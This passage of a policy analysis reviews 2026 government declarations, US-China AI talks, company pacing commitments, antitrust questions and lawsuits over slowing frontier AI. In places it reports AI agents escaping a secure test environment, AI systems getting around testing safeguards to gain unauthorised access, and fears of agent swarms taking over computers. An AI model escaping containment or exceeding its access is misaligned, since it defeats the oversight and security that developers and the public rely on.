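The panel issued its September warning about "unravelling" safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in, not to a proposal, so the warning is not evidence that campaigners influenced the panel. It may still have helped the campaigners, because governments can't easily dismiss a UN-appointed panel as a pressure group.

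Xi Jinping similarly told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should strengthen coordination against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. At the same summit he urged Asia-Pacific economies to use AI to upgrade their industries.

These positions are compatible with each other and with the foreign ministry's rejection of pacing, since a government can insist on human control without wanting slower development. They also predate the proposals. China's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same phrase about human control in October 2023, so Xi's use of it need not reflect the influence of employees or campaigners in 2026.

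### Declarations at the UN and in Paris

Finland and Norway led the broadest political declaration, which governments published on 21 September. The first list of signatories, in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Aguirre instead counts 22 countries. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and more leaders signed later.

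The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

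The last request is the closest any large group of governments has come to the institutions in the non-state proposals. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had already recommended capability thresholds, and nearly every proposal for a slowdown relies on verification. But the request was only to explore an institution, and the leaders did not say what states should do once AI had crossed a threshold, so states could convene and still let development continue.

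The text gives some evidence of where the leaders' concern came from. They cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Warnings from inside the industry had therefore reached them. But they named no proposal, and "executives" describes Amodei and the other chief executives better than it describes most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

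The signatories also have little direct control over the pace of AI. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, were not on the first list. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has some influence over the supply of chips, but Taiwan and South Korea were not on the list either.

Brakel (2026), director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, replied to the declaration in *We must pressure AI companies* and called for immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, which the leaders had not mentioned.

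A smaller group made more detailed commitments on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society signatories. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results. They also committed to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation.

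This is the clearest case of non-state groups taking part in a government declaration. Bengio signed for his organisation LawZero. AI Safety Connect, which had helped publish the statement against unsafe recursive self-improvement six weeks earlier, also signed. Their signatures show that they supported the text, but not that they helped write it or persuaded a government to accept something new. The signatories cited September's declaration as part of the groundwork, so much of the content may have come from diplomats.

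The French group CeSIA, which had co-led the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said that the Paris declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair for American companies. A promise to follow national standards adds little in the United States, where an executive order that Trump signed in June lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. The promise would mean more in countries that already have binding rules for AI.

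### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office, countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

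The British legislators who signed ControlAI's letter had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on superintelligence. He chose the same forum, but his compact does not include the ban they wanted. A British government would probably have thought of using its own G20 presidency without the letter. By 9 November, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) was already reporting that the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

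The compact's contents are closer to the declaration led by Finland and Norway, which also covered human control, incident reports and independent evaluation. They therefore more likely came from other governments than from ControlAI. The letter may still have made it politically harder for Burnham to do nothing, but there is no public evidence that it changed his plans.

The compact has an advantage over the earlier declarations because the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text he regarded as regulation. Britain might get a statement about human control that everyone could sign, since Xi has endorsed the principle and the American government accepts it for military decisions. Independent checks on American companies would be much harder to agree on.

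Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. This order adds to the delay. Britain could pass such a law without Trump's consent, and would then have tested rules to show other countries. If it waits for the G20, opposition from one member could hold up both the agreement and the law.

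### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI during a year in which they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines that outperform all humans (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

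ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the incident channel a priority in the meetings before the summit. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. For example, an American official might not know whether to report a model that had escaped a test but done no damage abroad.

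The results fall well short of the five outcomes that the Center for American Progress had proposed for talks on pacing.

| Proposed outcome | Reported result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emergency line for AI safety warnings | Agreed in September, without a clear definition of an incident |
| Shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None reported |
| Working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue on AI, due to meet again by November |
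| Joint declaration on publishing safety research | None reported |
| Statement by both presidents on loss of control | Xi's remarks on human control, and Bessent's account of an agreement on military decisions |

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that a human should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xiong's account of the meeting mentions only Xi's general call for human control, so the details depend on Bessent's account. It is also unclear what counts as a major action, or how much a human would have to do beyond approving an AI's recommendation.

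If both governments keep to the agreement, it would partly satisfy the Global Call's proposed red lines on nuclear command and autonomous weapons. It would limit one use of AI but would not slow AI development. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

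There is little sign that the proposals led to these talks. The presidents agreed in May to launch a dialogue, two months before *Pacing the Frontier* and *AI 2040* appeared. Several proposals included an emergency line, which Scher and colleagues placed in the early stages of their plan, but officials could have modeled a channel for AI incidents on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

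The two governments could still first discuss pacing in the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Regular meetings would let officials define a serious incident and then consider what each side should do after one. Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne mentions whether the dialogue had met by the November deadline. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have disputes over trade and chips to deal with (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

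### Binding steps

The US government has taken binding steps on AI, but none toward an international slowdown. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the government had no AI-specific safety law to use instead. Its use of the controls is hard to reconcile with Trump's later claim that the danger was a hoax. The government acted a month before the employees' statement, so the statement cannot have influenced that decision.

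On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. The Institute for Progress had recommended tighter controls in its report on pacing, but this may not have influenced the decision. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and the new rules followed a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The restrictions slow China's AI development without limiting American development, so they make it harder to persuade China to accept the kind of mutual limit in Plan A.

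The state laws that Bores and colleagues sponsored bind frontier developers directly, which shows that legislators can regulate these companies without a treaty. California enacted its law in September 2025 and New York followed in December, months before the employees asked the federal government for help. The laws deal mainly with safety plans, transparency and incidents, and they do not limit how fast developers can train new models.

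Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of September, according to Garekar. Its leaders said something should be done but had no firm plans, even though voters were growing more worried about AI and data centres. Members had made loose proposals, ranging from measures against biological and nuclear threats to a ban on superintelligence.

The Republican losses in November's midterm elections may give those proposals a better chance when the new Congress meets in January 2027. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so supporters of a binding limit would need to win over either many Republicans or Trump. A treaty would be harder, because the president has to agree to it before two-thirds of the Senate can approve it.

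## How AI companies responded

AI companies could act on the proposals without a law or treaty, because each can slow its own research at any time. A company can endorse action that others would have to take, commit to acting itself, or give up time, revenue or part of its lead while its rivals continue. Endorsements are the weakest sign of a company's intentions because they require almost nothing of it.

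| Date in 2026 | Conduct | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI suspends part of its training for two weeks | Cost |
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic support *Pacing the Frontier* | Endorsement |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit resident evaluators | Commitment |
| 12 September | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division back a slowdown | Endorsement |
| 23 September | Amodei and Altman ask the UN Security Council for safeguards | Endorsement |
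| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Commitment |
| 9 November | Ten companies sign the Paris declaration | Commitment |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a 14-day wait | Cost |

### Support for the employees' request

thezvi reproduces the statements in which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI thought AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to contribute to work on the necessary tools, led by the US government, alongside other laboratories and open-source developers. Anthropic wrote that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools.

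Neither company offered money or staff, or said what it would do if the government declined. They were asking others to build tools that did not yet exist, which required very little of them. The endorsements would still embarrass either company if it later lobbied against those tools.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On 7 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

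Two people still at Anthropic supported some of this. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

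These opinions are better evidence of what the staff believe than of how dangerous AI is. But they count against the theory that the warnings are marketing, because a company preparing to sell shares gains little when its safety researchers say publicly that it has no plan.

Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. OpenAI had suspended part of its training over the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier. In late September, according to Fortune, OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again and the company paused training a second time. The pauses delayed training, but OpenAI treated them as time for repairs and then went back to building stronger models.

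### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, five days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

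He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits resident outside evaluators and gives them the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

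Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders see how fast it was developing AI. Development would not slow until the second step. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

The first step addresses a weakness in what companies publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since begun working with resident evaluators, though it still has some control over what is included, as its cuts to METR's October report showed.

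### Agreement without a standard

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared. Three days later, Leicht had heard little substantive discussion of them from the rest of the industry. Leicht and Singer note that companies would first have to decide what pacing would limit, such as the models' capabilities, the computing power used for research, or the division of resources between building new systems and selling existing ones. Until they decide, nobody can tell whether a company that supports pacing is doing it.

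On 23 September, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke at a UN Security Council meeting that France had convened. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*. He and Amodei asked states to set safeguards and keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

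Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, took the executives to mean that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global governance. The Council was unlikely to impose anything on the companies that week, since the United States can veto any resolution. Both executives endorsed rules in their testimony, and it will be harder for either to oppose similar rules later.

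Six days later, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei thinks it does more than that, because it recommends steps similar to resident evaluators across the industry. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the signatories promised to supervise their work better, and a company can pass an audit of its procedures while moving as fast as it can.

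### A delay and a waiting period

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it announced a training delay of at least six weeks to reach a higher standard of alignment and security. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

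Holding back a release loses Anthropic sales but still lets its researchers use the model. The 14-day wait affects research directly, though only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This reassignment may set the company back the most, since it continues after training resumes.

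These measures are small compared with what Amodei asked for in September, when he hoped to gain an extra year or two. Six weeks is 6–12% of that, and Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests the real gain is smaller. Anthropic can also cancel any of the measures at any time. Even so, they are the clearest case of a leading company slowing part of its work without waiting for its rivals or for an accident.

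The essay also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is close to what the campaigners who want governments to restrict self-improvement until it is safe have proposed. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay the technology's benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

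Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but too small. One of his objections is that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination, as if a domestic slowdown alone could make the risk very small.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Any American company may slow down alone. Amodei's second step needs competitors to do it together, which could break antitrust law for the following reasons:

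1. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement can be informal, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.
2. AI companies compete by improving their models. If they agree to improve them more slowly, customers get less for their money than competition would have given them.
3. When competitors agree simply to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering excuses. With other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.
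4. Safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition.
5. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and the government can prosecute.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made much of this argument in a federal lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They sued on behalf of a proposed class of all paying US subscribers. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when the chief executives responded to Amodei, and trace its beginnings to the employees' statement in July. They accept that a company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press'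 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The suit appears to have little factual support. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay does not amount to an agreement to act, and the companies had not settled what pacing meant. The employees' statement was a request to the government, and antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government together.

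A serious agreement would be much easier to challenge in court. It would need measurable limits and evaluators to confirm that each company kept them, and the evaluators' reports would give plaintiffs strong evidence. Courts are therefore more likely to punish a verified slowdown than a vague one. Suppose, as in the earlier assurance game, that slowing together is worth 3 to each company and racing alone is worth 2. If joining the agreement carries an expected legal cost of more than 1, a company does better by racing, even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

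In September Amodei, anticipating the antitrust problem, asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would have helped, but subscribers could still have sued, so full protection needs a law. The government has granted similar relief before. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they coordinated medical supplies during the pandemic. A president who wants AI to go faster could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating, and Leicht notes that some people think Trump could do this.

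### Why David Sacks opposed a waiver

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He argued that they were at the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that they wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also accused them of seeking an approval process to replace product liability, and questioned METR's independence. In an interview summarised by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese news site, he called the two companies a duopoly that was using safety to bargain with the government.

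His first point undermines itself, since antitrust law may forbid two dominant competitors from agreeing not to build a product. They could lawfully slow down separately, but Google and SpaceX would then have a strong incentive to catch up.

Sacks's argument about cartels is stronger. Companies that meet to discuss the pace of research could easily discuss prices and release dates too. An antitrust exemption could reduce this risk if it covered only stated safety limits, expired after a year or two, and required a government official to attend every meeting. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further than Sacks in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a "ruse", though they too think safety talks should take place.

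Liability is a weaker substitute for regulation than Sacks suggests. It makes a company pay only after the harm, and only up to what the company owns. A developer worth $2 trillion would lose the same amount whether it caused $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion, and a court could do nothing for the victims of an AI that had escaped human control. From 9 December, Europe's strict liability rules will cover software sold on its own, so victims will not have to prove negligence. This will provide some evidence on how liability works for ordinary harms.

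Amodei answered the charge in November with positions that a company seeking shelter from lawsuits and regulators would be unlikely to take. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI laws should add to existing liability and that a company that obeyed them should still be liable for harm. He also wanted a federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

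### Who would lose from a slowdown

Investors have the most obvious reason to resist. In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market valuation of almost $2 trillion and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Investors would pay such prices only if they expected very fast growth. Both companies have to list their risks, perhaps including human extinction, in their prospectuses for investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public mission against returns to shareholders, which gives them some protection if they delay a profitable model.

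Chip makers would sell fewer chips if developers stopped building larger training clusters. The loss might be modest under a plan like Dean and Larsen's, which would move chips from research to other work, such as serving customers. Chip makers and Anthropic were quarrelling before the 2026 proposals. In June 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie.

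Developers of open-weight models fear that safety rules will shut them out. In July, David Sacks objected to calls to treat Chinese open models as the product of stolen technology. He said doing so would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic did not want the competition, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

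Rules written for large companies could hurt small ones even if nobody intended it. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Exempting developers below a certain size would solve most of this problem, but it would not help the maker of a frontier open-weight model. A dangerous version can't be recalled after release, so any rule that seriously addressed the danger would have to cover such a model at least in part.

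### Self-interest and danger

If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would stay ahead. Karpf notes that the company had just had two profitable quarters when Amodei called for pacing. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls on China, which favor Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors.

Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but replies that Anthropic's success pulls its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race for better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety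 woefully inadequate. If he is right, the improvement in safety does not make up for the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so it is a weak argument for being first.

Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance and weapons. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she says that nobody can trust the industry to regulate itself, but that people should believe its leaders when they call their technology dangerous. She wants Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to write strict rules that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

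The most sensible response to the charge of self-interest is that the evidence of danger does not depend on Amodei's honesty, because Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself. His motives matter more for how the rules are designed. Lawmakers can accept his warning and still refuse him a broad waiver, choose the evaluators themselves, or set limits that restrict the leading company more than those behind it.

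### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

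The companies' warnings to the Security Council make it hard for them to argue that the danger is imaginary. They can still argue, as Amodei does, that careful development makes the risks very small and that stopping would leave the technology to less careful developers. The plaintiffs may also have trouble proving an injury. A private party suing under California's main unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and most of the harm the plaintiffs fear would occur in the future.

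The subscribers are suing the companies for agreeing to slow down, and the nonprofits are suing them for not stopping. A company could satisfy both groups by stopping alone, but every one of these companies says competition prevents that. A court order that stopped all five would remove that excuse without any agreement between them, though it would not bind developers in China.
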